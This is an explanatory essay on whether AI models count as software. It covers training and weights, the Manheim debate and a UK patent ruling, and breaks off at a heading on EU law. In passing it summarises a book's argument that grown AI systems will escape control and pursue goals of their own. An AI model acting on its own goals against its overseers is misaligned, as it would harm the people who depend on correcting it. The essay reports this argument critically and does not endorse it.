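# Is AI Software? How AI Systems Differ from Ordinary Programs, and What Follows for Regulation

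## What software is, and what an AI system is made of

Software is the set of instructions that makes a computer do a particular job. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reach their users as apps and websites, and they contain a good deal of ordinary software. Their central component, however, is a file of numbers, often billions of them, that no programmer wrote. Another program computed the numbers from examples. People disagree about whether this file counts as software. The disagreement has practical consequences because the laws and working habits developed for software are based on the assumption that someone wrote the instructions, can read them, and can correct any that are wrong.

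### How people make ordinary software

Work on an ordinary program starts with a specification, which states what the program must do. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, the contents list of the society's guide to software engineering, lists a chapter on such requirements first. Programmers then write source code, which is instructions in a programming language that people can read and edit. In many languages, a tool called a compiler turns the source code into a program that the computer can run, a step called the build.

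The programmer then tests the program. Manheim's essay *AI Is Not Software* (2024) describes the usual kind of test, the unit test, in which the programmer sets a group of cases and the correct result for each beforehand, and a single failure shows that the program is incorrect. Someone then corrects the faulty source code and rebuilds the program. A patch is a change of this kind. It corrects a known fault, and the programmer can check it on its own.

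A spam filter illustrates the whole cycle. Suppose a small firm specifies that a message goes to the spam folder if it contains either the word "free" and a link, or two or more links, and that everything else goes to the inbox. The source code, put into plain English, is three lines long.

```
1  if the message contains "free" and at least one link: spam
2  if the message contains two or more links: spam
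3  otherwise: inbox
```

The programmer tests the filter on four messages.

| Message | Times "free" appears | Links | Right folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Free phone, free case, order here" | 2 | 1 | Spam |
| B. "Cheap pills" | 0 | 2 | Spam |
| C. "Are you free for lunch?" | 1 | 0 | Inbox |
| D. "Minutes of Monday's meeting" | 0 | 1 | Inbox |

The filter sorts all four messages correctly, and the firm starts using it. A week later a colleague writes "The museum is free on Sunday" and adds a link to the opening hours, and the message lands in the spam folder. Someone opens the source code and finds the cause in line 1. The code follows the specification, so the mistake is in the specification, which is also written down. The programmer changes line 1 to let through senders from the firm's address book, runs the four old tests and a new one, and installs the patch. Line 2 has not changed,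 so the filter sorts messages with two links as before.

Real programs can run to millions of lines, and finding a fault can take weeks, but programmers are searching through text that somebody wrote.

### The same filter, learned from four messages

Now let a program find the rule. The programmer decides only what form it will take:

score = w₁ × (times "free" appears) + w₂ × (number of links)

A score above 0.5 means spam. The two numbers w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and the programmer does not choose them. Both start at zero.

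Training automatically adjusts the weights to improve the scores. The training program scores the four messages and subtracts each score from its target, which is 1 for spam and 0 for the inbox, to get the error. For each weight, it multiplies each message's error by the count that goes with that weight, adds up the results, and adds one tenth of the total to the weight. On the first pass every score is 0, so the errors are 1 for messages A and B and 0 for C and D. "Free" appears twice in A and never in B, so w₁ rises by 0.1 × (2 + 0) = 0.2. A has one link and B has two, so w₂ rises by 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. The program then repeats these steps with the new weights.

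| Passes completed | w₁ ("free") | w₂ (links) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Many | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

With the final weights, A and B score above 0.8, C scores 0.23 and D scores 0.42. The learned filter gets all four right, as the written one did. It also makes the same mistake of sending the museum message to spam, because that message contains one "free" and one link and scores 0.23 + 0.42 = 0.65.

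The code multiplies, adds and compares correctly, even though the result is wrong. The weights show that the link contributed most of the score, but not why a link should count for 0.42. The reason lies in the four training messages. The only one with both "free" and a link was spam, and no innocent message of that kind was there to lower the weights. The cause of the mistake is therefore a missing example, which doesn't correspond to any line in any file.

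The natural remedy is to add the museum message to the training set, marked "inbox", and train again. The weights fall to about 0.15 and 0.36, but the message still scores a little over 0.5 and goes to spam, because training reduces the total error over all the messages without guaranteeing that any one of them is sorted correctly. If the programmer includes the message twice, the weights become 0.10 and 0.325, and the filter sorts all five messages correctly. By then every message's score has changed, and the score of A, which is plainly spam, has dropped from 0.88 to 0.525.

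### From two weights to billions

In *microgpt* (2026), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy presents a model of the same type as the ones behind chatbots, cut down to the smallest size at which it still works. The program is a single file of 200 lines. It trains the model on about 32,000 first names, and the model then makes up new ones. The model has 4,192 weights, which begin as small random numbers.

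At each step the program takes one name and has the model predict every letter from the letters before it. The error, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next letter. The loss is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After 1,000 steps the loss has fallen from about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, and the model produces names such as "karai" and "vialan". None of the program's 200 lines contains a rule about which letters make a plausible name, so whatever the model has learned about names is in its 4,192 weights.

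GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had 1.6 billion weights, and Karpathy puts modern ones at hundreds of billions. Training has grown too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples. The result is a foundation model, a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model.

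Much of the adapting is fine-tuning, which is further and usually much shorter training of an existing model. A hospital supplier might continue training a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. One popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones added on top (Husom, Nylund and Prillard, 2026, *Wasted large language models*).

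Using a trained model is called inference. The model takes an input, combines it with the weights and gives an output, as the filter did with the museum message. The weights normally stay fixed during inference.

### Four layers

An AI product therefore has parts of quite different origin, and it helps to separate them into four layers.

| Layer | Who or what made it | Form | In the spam filter |
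|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Programmers, often with AI assistance | Source code | The loop that adjusts w₁ and w₂ |
| Weights | The training code, from data that the developer chose | A file of numbers | 0.23 and 0.42 |
| Inference code | Programmers, often with AI assistance | Source code | The line that multiplies, adds and compares |
| Application | Programmers and product teams, often at another firm | Source code, settings and instructions in plain language | The mail program that counts words and moves messages |

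The layers containing source code can be small. Simon Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes another of Karpathy's projects, a working imitation of ChatGPT with training code, inference code and a web page to chat on. It has about 8,000 lines of code. Running it for four hours on rented machines costs roughly $100 and produces a model that can hold a simple conversation. Commercial systems have far more code, but their weights are also large. Husom and colleagues report that a language model's file is usually between a few gigabytes and several hundred.

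The training data is not a layer of the finished product, since the model will run as before if the developer deletes the data. But the data did more than anything else to determine the weights, so it is hard to say what corresponds to source code in an AI system. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) raise this difficulty in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. They point out that in traditional software the code, the compiler and the licence were clearly separate, and a person with the source code had a good chance of explaining and reproducing what the program did. For foundation models, they leave open whether the dataset should count as the source code of the weights, or whether the model itself is the thing to edit.

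The fourth layer is the one that users see. A developer who builds on a foundation model usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives with each user's request. The developer may also add filters that block harmful requests or answers, and tools that let the model search the web or a company's files. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) lists the components of a program that summarises meetings: the foundation model with its training data and training system, whatever went into the fine-tuning, the documents that the program retrieves, the system prompt, and the software on the user's screen. If the program's summary of a doctor's appointment contains a test result that nobody mentioned, any of these components may be the cause. One possibility the paper raises is that the training data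 included outdated textbooks or novels set in hospitals.

### Model and system

An AI model is the weights and the structure they fit into, and an AI system is the model plus the software and tools around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components.

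Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions, and found that the line between "AI model" and "AI system" was often ambiguous or inconsistent. Under their own test, a component belongs to a model if it consists of trained numbers, as the weights and a LoRA adapter do. A system prompt is therefore not part of the model, however strongly it affects the answers. Neither is a database that the model consults, nor the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. A filter that works from a list of banned words also belongs only to the system, but a trained filter contains a model of its own.

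Sun and colleagues define the model as the trained weights plus the architecture, the exact plan of multiplications and additions that combines the weights with the input. They include the architecture because the weights do nothing without it. In the spam filter, the architecture is the formula for the score, which a person wrote. So even the model in the narrow sense is partly a human design, although that design contains nothing specific to spam.

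Companies have not used the words "model" and "system" consistently either. OpenAI published a "model card" describing GPT-3's abilities and limits, then switched to the term "system card" with GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that belong to the product around the model.

### Which layer is the question about?

Nobody disputes that the training code, the inference code and most of the application are software. People disagree about the weights, partly because they use one word for different layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls general-purpose AI systems "software programmes", which is a fair description of ChatGPT with its chat window and web access. The report's glossary also defines a model as a computer program, but adds that most models today learn from data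 "rather than being explicitly programmed".

Husom and colleagues count the numbers themselves as software because they amount to low-level instructions that a computer carries out, even though no one wrote them. *AI Is Not Software* accepts that the code that builds a model is software but denies that the model is. The *Glossary* of the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output, which fits either view. All three would give the same account of how the filter got 0.23 and 0.42. The disagreement is over whether two numbers produced that way, or two hundred billion of them, belong in the same category as the three lines that the programmer wrote.

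## The argument that AI is not software, and the replies

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, wrote *AI Is Not Software* in January 2024 for readers outside the field. He granted that everything that runs on a computer is software in a certain sense, but argued that the word gives people false expectations of chatbots and image generators, and that discussions of ethics and policy go wrong as a result.

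### Manheim's case

Manheim starts with things that people make or do on computers but don't call software. Wedding photographs are files produced with camera and editing software. But if the pictures are bad, the couple blames the photographer, and nobody uses unit tests to check the album. If the files are lost, there is no source code that could be run to recreate them. A video call also depends on software, but whether the meeting goes well depends on the people in it, and anyone who wants a different outcome has to call them back and persuade them.

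He then turns to generative AI, beginning with how people make it. He says that training "grows" the model and that no human has chosen its numbers or even seen them.

Manheim argues that a generative model also runs differently from an ordinary program, which follows instructions that somebody wrote. The model uses its weights to estimate how probable different responses are, and those estimates determine its output. He adds that the program "isn't executing code that produces the output", and programmers objected sharply to that sentence.

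The most practical part of the essay is its contrast between how software and AI fail. In his account, ordinary software fails only in ways that its programmers' instructions determine. A new AI model has no list of requested features, so its developers find out what it can do by trying it, often on tests designed for people, and they expect some wrong answers. To change its behaviour, they usually fine-tune the model or reword the prompts rather than go back to the training data and training algorithm, which are the nearest thing it has to source code.

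Manheim regards the way people use AI as perhaps the smallest difference between AI and software. A search engine finds a stock photograph of something that exists, while an image generator such as DALL-E 3 makes a picture of something that does not. This point is weak, since video games have drawn imaginary landscapes for decades and people call them software.

The comparison with photographs is weaker than it seems, because a photograph is only looked at, while weights help turn an input into an output. One commenter wrote that code is data "of type function", meaning data that a computer can run on other data, and that weights are of that type too. The comparison with a video call is better. A person controls the face on the screen, and Manheim asked his critics whether the thing that controls a chatbot's answer is any more usefully described as software or data than the person is. But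 the weights are inside the computer, unlike the person on a call.

### Software 2.0, and "grown, not crafted"

Six years earlier, Andrej Karpathy had described the same process and called the result software. In November 2017, O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) featured his blog post "Software 2.0", which forecast that many programmers would stop maintaining complicated code and instead collect, clean and label data for neural networks. Notes on a later lecture, Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), give his definitions. Software 1.0 consists of explicit instructions from a programmer. Software 2.0 is in a much less readable language, such as the weights of a network, and training is a search through possible programs.

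In the spam filter example, each pair of values for w₁ and w₂ makes a slightly different filter, so the possible filters form a plane, and training moves across it from (0, 0) to (0.23, 0.42). The search works because the plane is continuous. A filter with w₂ at 0.41 behaves almost exactly like one with w₂ at 0.40, so the training program can work out whether a small step in some direction will reduce the error. Source code gives a search much less guidance, because changing one character in line 1 of the written filter may stop it from running at all.

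In *Verifiability* (2025), Karpathy concluded that Software 1.0 easily automates tasks people can specify, while Software 2.0 easily automates tasks they can verify. A task is verifiable in his sense if an automatic process can score any attempt at it and the model can start again and make a great many attempts. Mathematics and coding meet these conditions, while creative and strategic work lags behind. Karpathy has consistently called these systems "software". In a June 2025 talk, reported in *What's Software 3.0?* (2025), he added a third version, in which people program a language model by writing to it in plain language.

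Karpathy and Manheim agree on nearly all the facts. Karpathy writes for engineers, and he gives software a new version number to tell them that their trade now includes something else. Manheim worries about what people who know software mainly as users will assume if AI is called software, and he writes for them.

A third description of modern AI, "grown, not crafted", comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* accepts that AIs are code running on computers, but says they are unlike handcrafted software and break many of the assumptions people make about inventions.

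People who build AI also describe it as grown. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, credits the comparison to Chris Olah, a fellow co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei writes that a video game character says a line because a person programmed it to, whereas the developers of a generative model only set the conditions for growth, as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, also calls the technology closer to something grown than something made, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg points out that someone can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

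The book uses this image as the first step of an argument. As Mind Matters (2025) summarizes it, AI is grown, people lose control over what they grow, and the resulting minds will pursue goals of their own. The Mind Matters writer, who thinks that text generators cannot think at all, questions whether AI really is grown. The step from growing to losing control looks weaker than the claim that AI is grown. Gardeners who know no botany still reliably get tomatoes from tomato seeds. The facts about training establish that nobody designed the model's mechanism in detail, but calling the model "grown" does not settle how much control its developers have.

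### What programmers said in reply

Several people who objected to Manheim's essay write software themselves, and they said that software has never been only instructions. A video game comes with image files, and a business system may have a configuration file full of constants that one engineer tuned by trial and error and nobody else understands. If these files are part of the software, it is hard to see why a file of weights should not be.

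The boundary between code and data can also move. A compiler takes source code as data, and an interpreter, which runs a program directly from its text, treats data as code. A programmer could copy a neural network's weights into the source code as fixed numbers. The learned spam filter would then look like this:

```
1  score = 0.23 × (times "free" appears) + 0.42 × (number of links)
2  if the score is above 0.5: spam
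3  otherwise: inbox
```

This is source code by any ordinary standard. A programmer could correct the museum mistake by hand, since changing 0.42 to 0.26 happens to sort all five messages correctly. The same operation on a large language model would give a program with hundreds of billions of numbers, which no one could read or sensibly edit. A computer would run both programs in the same way, and the difference is that a person can follow only the short one. So if the short program is software, it is hard to deny that the long one is too.

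Manheim's remark that no code produces the output is wrong as it stands. Inference is a program that multiplies and adds, instruction by instruction. Even the randomness in a chatbot's wording comes from a pseudorandom number generator. With the same starting number and set-up, the program can repeat its answer exactly, and an engineer can stop it halfway and change any value. Manheim replied to his critics that the weights are a different artefact from the software that does the multiplying. That distinction is fair, but in making it he gives up the claim that no code produces the output.

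Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, illustrates the difficulty. For years it judged positions by rules that people had written. Its developers added a neural network in version 12 and later removed the hand-written rules. Players had no reason to notice, because the program still suggested good moves. Yet on a strict reading of Manheim's title, the part that judges positions stopped being software at some point during this change.

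The critics also thought he had made ordinary software sound more reliable and easier to debug than it is. Programs fail because of unexpected inputs, damaged data, faulty hardware and, occasionally, cosmic rays that flip bits in memory. Tests are often missing, and some are wrong. One engineer described intermittent faults whose cause a team never finds during the life of the project. The team can only measure how often the system fails, as people do with AI. Another commenter, gjm, gave monstrous Excel spreadsheets as an example of software that nobody debugs like a conventional program, and suggested that AI is like that "but more so".

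This is a good answer to the simple version of Manheim's contrast, but it does not remove the contrast altogether. With an old and tangled program, the obstacle is usually the time it takes to read the code. Somebody wrote each line for a reason, even if the reason is lost, whereas the 0.42 in the learned filter never had a reason of that kind. Testing raises a similar problem. One critic noted that programmers can write unit tests for a model if they fix the random starting number and the temperature. That makes the output repeatable, but a unit test also needs a right answer that somebody wrote down beforehand. A question about the capital of France has one, but many different summaries of a contract could be good.

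The most constructive reply came from a commenter who took a systems engineer's view. No part of a machine is perfectly reliable, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and arrange the parts to compensate. The commenter's example was the Tesla Cybertruck, which has two front steering motors with separate controllers, network links and power supplies. Engineers can treat an AI model as another unreliable part. Ordinary software around it can check whether the current input resembles the training data, how confident the model is and how much harm a mistake would do, and can hand control to something simpler, such as the brakes, when needed.

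Models that have learned from similar data may make similar mistakes, which would make them more likely to fail together. If each of two models fails on 1 case in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail on only 1 case in 10,000. If the second model instead fails on half of the cases the first fails on, both fail on 1 case in 200, which is fifty times as often. In the discussion under Manheim's follow-up essay, an engineer raised the same worry in the context of safety, naming coordinated failure between AI systems as the one major difference from ordinary engineering.

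Manheim answered that these methods work equally well for factories and construction projects. Manufacturers also use statistics to control the variation that human workers introduce, and no one concludes that workers are the same kind of thing as motors. He is right that wrapping a component in software doesn't make the component software. But the engineer's point still holds, because a regulator who cares how often a car steers off the road can set a limit for the whole car without deciding what to call the model inside it.

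### "Deepware"

A few weeks later, David Manheim tried again in *Technologies and Terminology*, with a good deal of help from the researcher Abram Demski, and conceded that in one sense he had been wrong. He thought the best response had come from gjm, who wrote that an AI system is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. Chemistry explains some illnesses, and drugs treat them. Similarly, training sometimes becomes unstable because the adjustments to the weights grow or shrink out of control, and engineers have standard fixes in code. But chemistry is little help in understanding why a friend changed jobs, and gjm thought that code is about as little help in understanding most of what an AI system does.

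With this comparison, Manheim no longer needs to deny that AI consists of software, since nobody denies that bodies consist of chemicals. He only needs to show that another level of description is more useful. He points to who does the work as one sign of this. A doctor knows some biochemistry but doesn't claim to be a chemist. Likewise, some people in AI write prompts that a product depends on, and others analyse networks mathematically, without writing any code.

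Demski contributed a history of technology in layers: tools, machines, electric devices, electronic devices, and digital devices. Each layer mostly rests on the one before. Manheim recalls that Pong was a circuit designed by engineers, whereas later video games were programs. Programming became a profession of its own. A hardware enthusiast in those years who called "software" a misleading word, because every program is a physical pattern in a machine and does nothing that hardware cannot do, would have been right about the physics but would not have predicted that change. Demski and Manheim believe that machine learning is a shift of the same size, and they call the new layer "deepware", a name suggested by a commenter.

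They also offer a test for when a change is large enough to count as a new layer. Type checking was a new idea within programming, but people could explain it in terms they already used for finding errors in programs. The move from circuits to programs, by contrast, needed new mathematics, such as the theory of what a general-purpose computer can compute, because the physics of circuits was of little use. Deep learning is a new layer if it needs its own concepts in the same way. If the old concepts can explain it, gjm's spreadsheet is the better comparison.

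Gerald Monroe, one of the commenters, doubted that neural networks would stay so hard to understand. He wrote that early electronics were baffling too, with vacuum tubes that often blew, but engineers learned to build reliable circuits in separate layers. He thought they might do the same with networks by training them on cleaner data and dividing them into parts that people can test one by one. Manheim accepted that "deepware" could become a misnomer, as "floppy disk" did once the disks came in hard cases, but he still expected each part to be as hard to understand as the whole network is now.

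The comparison with hardware is the best point in either essay, but it supports keeping existing rules as well as adding new ones. Computers were still electrical appliances after software became a subject of its own, and the rules that prevent electric shocks still applied to them. If AI is a new layer on top of software, rules about software may likewise still apply to it, along with new ones, because a separate name does not exempt it from the rules for the layers below.

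### What a category mistake is

People who object to calling AI "software" often say that doing so is a category error, which is a stronger charge than saying it is unhelpful. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" in the first half of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives "The number two is blue" as a typical case. The sentence is grammatical but odd in a different way from a plain falsehood such as 2 + 2 = 5. Ryle used such sentences to sort things into categories. For example, Ryle and Saturday belong to different categories because "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" makes sense and "Saturday is in bed" does not.

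Ryle's best-known illustration is a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way all of these are organised. In a passage quoted by the blogger Crawford, Ryle says the interesting mistakes come from people who use a concept perfectly well in familiar situations but put it in the wrong category when they think abstractly. He was mainly arguing against the belief that the mind is a separate thing alongside the body, which he called one big category mistake.

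Philosophers have not managed to define "category mistake". The dictionary definition, giving something a quality that can properly belong only to things of another category, is too broad. It covers "Two is odd", since only odd numbers can be odd, but that sentence is merely false. For a long time most philosophers followed Ryle in holding that category mistakes are meaningless. Others, including W. V. Quine, thought that philosophers were just reacting to the silliness of the sentences.

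By this standard, "AI is software" is not a category mistake, because it makes sense, people can give reasons for and against it, and it is true on some definitions. Some more specific statements come closer to being one. Suppose a manager hears that a chatbot has insulted a customer and asks which line of the weights contains the insult. This resembles the visitor's question about the university, because the weights have no lines and the insult need not be stored in any one place. The manager has used the idea of a faulty line correctly for years and is now misapplying it to the weights.

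Most writers who call treating AI as software a category error use the term loosely. The economics blog Streetwise Professor, for instance, calls it one because another copy of a program costs practically nothing, while AI needs expensive chips, buildings and power. That is a claim about costs, which evidence can confirm or refute, and it does not depend on whether the sentence "AI is software" has meaning.

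### When two artefacts are of the same kind

Philosophers who study artefacts, things people make for a purpose, offer better concepts for the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a technical artefact by its function (what people want it to do) and its structure (how it does it). Different structures can serve the same function. A screwdriver, for example, may be all metal, have a plastic handle or run on electricity.

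The definitions of software in the same entry disagree about whether AI qualifies. Peter Suber counts any pattern that a machine could read and execute, and concludes that even hardware is software. His definition clearly covers AI, but it is broad enough to cover a brick as well. William Duncan requires instructions in a programming language that serve as a specification for the machine. The three lines above, with the weights written in, would meet this requirement, but a file containing only the weights probably would not. James Moor thinks the line between software and hardware is practical and depends on the job, so what a circuit engineer calls software may be hardware to a programmer. If he is right, inspecting the weights cannot settle whether they are software, and it makes more sense to ask what someone needs the category for.

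Specification is the most useful idea here. Raymond Turner holds that a description becomes a specification when people give it authority over the artefact, so that if the two disagree, the artefact is wrong. By contrast, when a scientific model of the weather disagrees with the weather, the model needs correcting. Turner admits that this authority is an ideal and that people do revise specifications, as the owners of the spam filter did after the museum message.

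Giuseppe Primiero divides a computing system into six levels, from what somebody wants it to do down to the running machine. The two spam filters compare as follows at each level.

| Level | Written filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Keep spam out of the inbox | The same |
| Specification | A rule that covers every message | Four marked messages and a way of measuring error |
| Algorithm | Check two conditions in order | Add up weighted counts and compare with 0.5 |
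| Source code | Three lines that a person wrote | A formula that a person wrote, with numbers from training |
| Machine code | Ordinary instructions | Ordinary instructions |
| Execution | An ordinary computer | An ordinary computer |

The filters have the same purpose and run on the same machinery, so by function they are the same kind of thing. People made them differently, but if software had to be written by hand, a compiler's output would not count either. However, someone can explain compiled code from its source text, while the learned numbers have only the training data and the training procedure behind them.

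The gap at the level of specification matters more. The four marked messages have authority in Turner's sense, since the filter is wrong if it puts message C in the spam folder, but they don't specify how to treat any other message. Before anyone wrote about the museum, the firm had a written rule that put such a message in the spam folder, but it had no instruction about how the learned filter should treat one.

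The gap is wider for large models, because their developers intend them for uses that nobody has listed. Developers now publish statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and people fault a model when it departs from them. These statements work as specifications, so Manheim went too far when he wrote that there is no specification at all for what a new model should do. But the statements are so general that two careful readers can disagree about whether a given answer complies.

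### Three claims under one title

Manheim's title can mean that AI does not consist of software, that the concepts people use for software do not explain what AI does, or that rules written for software work badly for AI. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and much of the argument in the comments on his essays came from people answering different claims.

The claim about composition is false. Most layers of an AI system are ordinary code, people designed the architecture that Sun and colleagues count as part of the model, and a computer can use the weights only by running a program. Software has always included data, so the weights can be called data and still be part of software, and Manheim himself conceded the point. The claim can still matter in law, because some statutes depend on whether something counts as software, and the UK Supreme Court has had to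 consider whether a neural network is a computer program.

The claim about explanation is largely true of a large model's particular answers. Amodei writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chose certain words or made an occasional mistake. Reading the inference code doesn't help, since the same code would run a model that gave different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that a true statement about what something consists of may explain very little about what it does. In *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on their book's site, they compare calling AIs "just math" to calling humans "just biochemistry".

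According to another page on that site, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" this problem, and later told the UK Parliament the same. Researchers who study the insides of models publicly rejected the claim.

Researchers have since made real progress in a field called interpretability, and the kind of progress supports Demski and Manheim. Amodei reports that researchers at Anthropic found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may have a billion or more. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They also traced how features act on one another. When asked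 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin.

That explanation of why the model answered "Austin" consists of features and connections that no programmer put there or named, and that researchers had to discover. If such explanations keep improving, models will become less mysterious but no closer to source code. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) described the work as unfinished. It quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying that checking models for bad behaviour was becoming really hard and would need new techniques, such as looking inside the model.

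The claim about explanation has two limits. First, many failures of AI products happen in the ordinary code, as when a connection times out, and a programmer can explain those. Second, trained models are less unusual among technologies than the contrast with software suggests. A contributor to *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* sorts engineered things by whether their makers can readily explain their behavior. Makers can do so for bridges, planes and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but not for trained models, cultivated plants or most medicines. The lack of an explanation has not by itself stopped people from selling or regulating any of the last three.

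Deciding whether AI is software does not settle whether rules written for software work badly for AI, because those rules make different assumptions. Suppose a law required the seller of a spam filter to correct any reported mistake within thirty days and leave the rest of the filter's behaviour unchanged. The firm with the written filter could comply by editing line 1. The firm with the learned filter could retrain it, but that would change every message's score, and the firm could not guarantee in advance that all the other messages would stay in the same folders. A law that allowed a filter to misplace at most one honest message in a thousand would work equally well for both firms.

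## How courts and agencies have classified AI

Courts and agencies usually consider whether AI is software when they need to determine whether a rule about software or AI applies to a particular product. The UK Supreme Court was considering a patent application, the European Union was deciding which products its AI law would regulate, and US agencies were writing security advice and export controls. Their answers differ mostly because the rules have different purposes.

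### A recommendation system at the UK Supreme Court

The company Emotional Perception AI wanted a UK patent on a system that recommends songs, videos and other files. A person who likes one song gets another that should produce a similar feeling. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court*, a barrister's account of the case, explains that a neural network learns to reproduce the similarities people perceive between files, using only physical properties that a computer can measure. After training, the network's weights stay fixed. According to the legal site Sprintlaw, the network then turns each file into a vector, or list of numbers, and the system recommends files whose vectors are similar to the vector of the user's file.

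The European Patent Convention and the UK's Patents Act 1977 do not allow patents on "programs for computers" as such. The company therefore had an interest in showing that its AI was not a program, while the patent office argued that it was. The case went through four stages in under four years, and the answer changed twice.

| Date | Who decided | Is the network a program? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
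| June 2022 | Hearing officer at the patent office | Yes | Application refused |
| November 2023 | High Court | No | Refusal overturned |
| July 2024 | Court of Appeal | Yes, its weights and biases are | Refusal restored |
| February 2026 | Supreme Court | Yes, the whole network is | Refusal overturned, case sent back to the hearing officer |

(Biases, like weights, are numbers learned in training, and each one shifts a result up or down.) Mondaq's *Emotional Perception* reports that the High Court's judgment drew wide criticism, partly for its narrow definition of a program. The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment eight months later in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks -v- Emotional Perception AI* (2024).

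The company argued that a neural network built directly as an electronic circuit contains no program, because the circuit has no central processor that receives and executes instructions one after another. It said a network simulated on an ordinary computer does exactly the same thing, so that network can't be a program either. The patent office replied that the weights and biases instruct the machine to perform a specific task, and that people program it by training it.

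The UK Supreme Court gave the final, unanimous ruling in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) on 11 February. It thought the Court of Appeal's definition of a computer, "a machine which processes information", was too broad, since it would include an oven, a smoke detector and an old jukebox. The company's definition would tie the law to the kind of computer that is common now and exclude analogue and quantum machines. The court defined "program" broadly, as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. A neural network fits this definition because it takes in numbers and applies a series of mathematical operations to produce other numbers. It isn't hardware, since different kinds of machine can run the same network.

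The two higher courts disagreed about what counts as the program. The Court of Appeal said it was the weights and biases. The Supreme Court included the whole network, with the arrangement of the artificial neurons and the function that each applies. The Supreme Court's view is more convincing because weights do nothing without an architecture. It also brings the court's "program" close to what Sun and colleagues call a model.

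According to the headnotes in IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are "programs for computers"* (2026), a case-law site's entry on the judgment, the network is still a program even if a manufacturer freezes the weights into a circuit and makes identical copies. Suppose a firm built the learned spam filter this way, with one component that multiplies by 0.23 and another by 0.42. Nobody could change the numbers without making a new circuit, but the circuit would sort every message just as the version on an ordinary computer does. The company in the case had relied on this likeness to argue that neither version was a program. The court accepted the likeness but concluded that both versions were programs.

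It also did not matter that no human had written the instructions. The court found no justification for treating instructions created by a computer differently in law from those created by a person, so the method by which the computer creates them makes no difference. The earlier point about compilers rests on the same reasoning. Manheim's argument starts from the fact that nobody chose the numbers, and in patent law that fact is irrelevant under this ruling. The ruling does not address his point about explanation, because nobody had asked the court whether a person could read or correct the network.

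### Why the company still won its appeal

The exclusion covers programs only "as such", and the meaning of those two words decided the appeal. Since October 2006, British courts had followed the approach in *Aerotel*, in which an examiner identified what the invention added to existing knowledge and then asked whether that contribution fell solely within the excluded matter. The European Patent Office rejected this approach a month later because it confused whether something is an invention with whether it is new. The European office instead uses an "any hardware" test, under which a claim that involves a piece of physical equipment, however ordinary, is not a claim to a program as such.

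The Supreme Court dropped *Aerotel* after almost twenty years and adopted the European test. Emotional Perception's claims met that test because they include a database, a communications network and a user's device, and because the neural network itself can run only on hardware of some kind.

The court called this a very low hurdle, and the finding that the network is a program may still count against the company later. Before considering whether an invention is new and inventive, examiners must now take an "intermediate step" of setting aside any features that contribute nothing to the technical character of the invention as a whole. A program can contribute to that character, but the applicant no longer gets credit for it automatically. The judges did not decide whether a better way to match songs by mood is technical enough. They sent the application back to the hearing officer because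 no British tribunal had ever applied the new step and they had not heard detailed argument about it.

### The European Union's line between AI and simpler software

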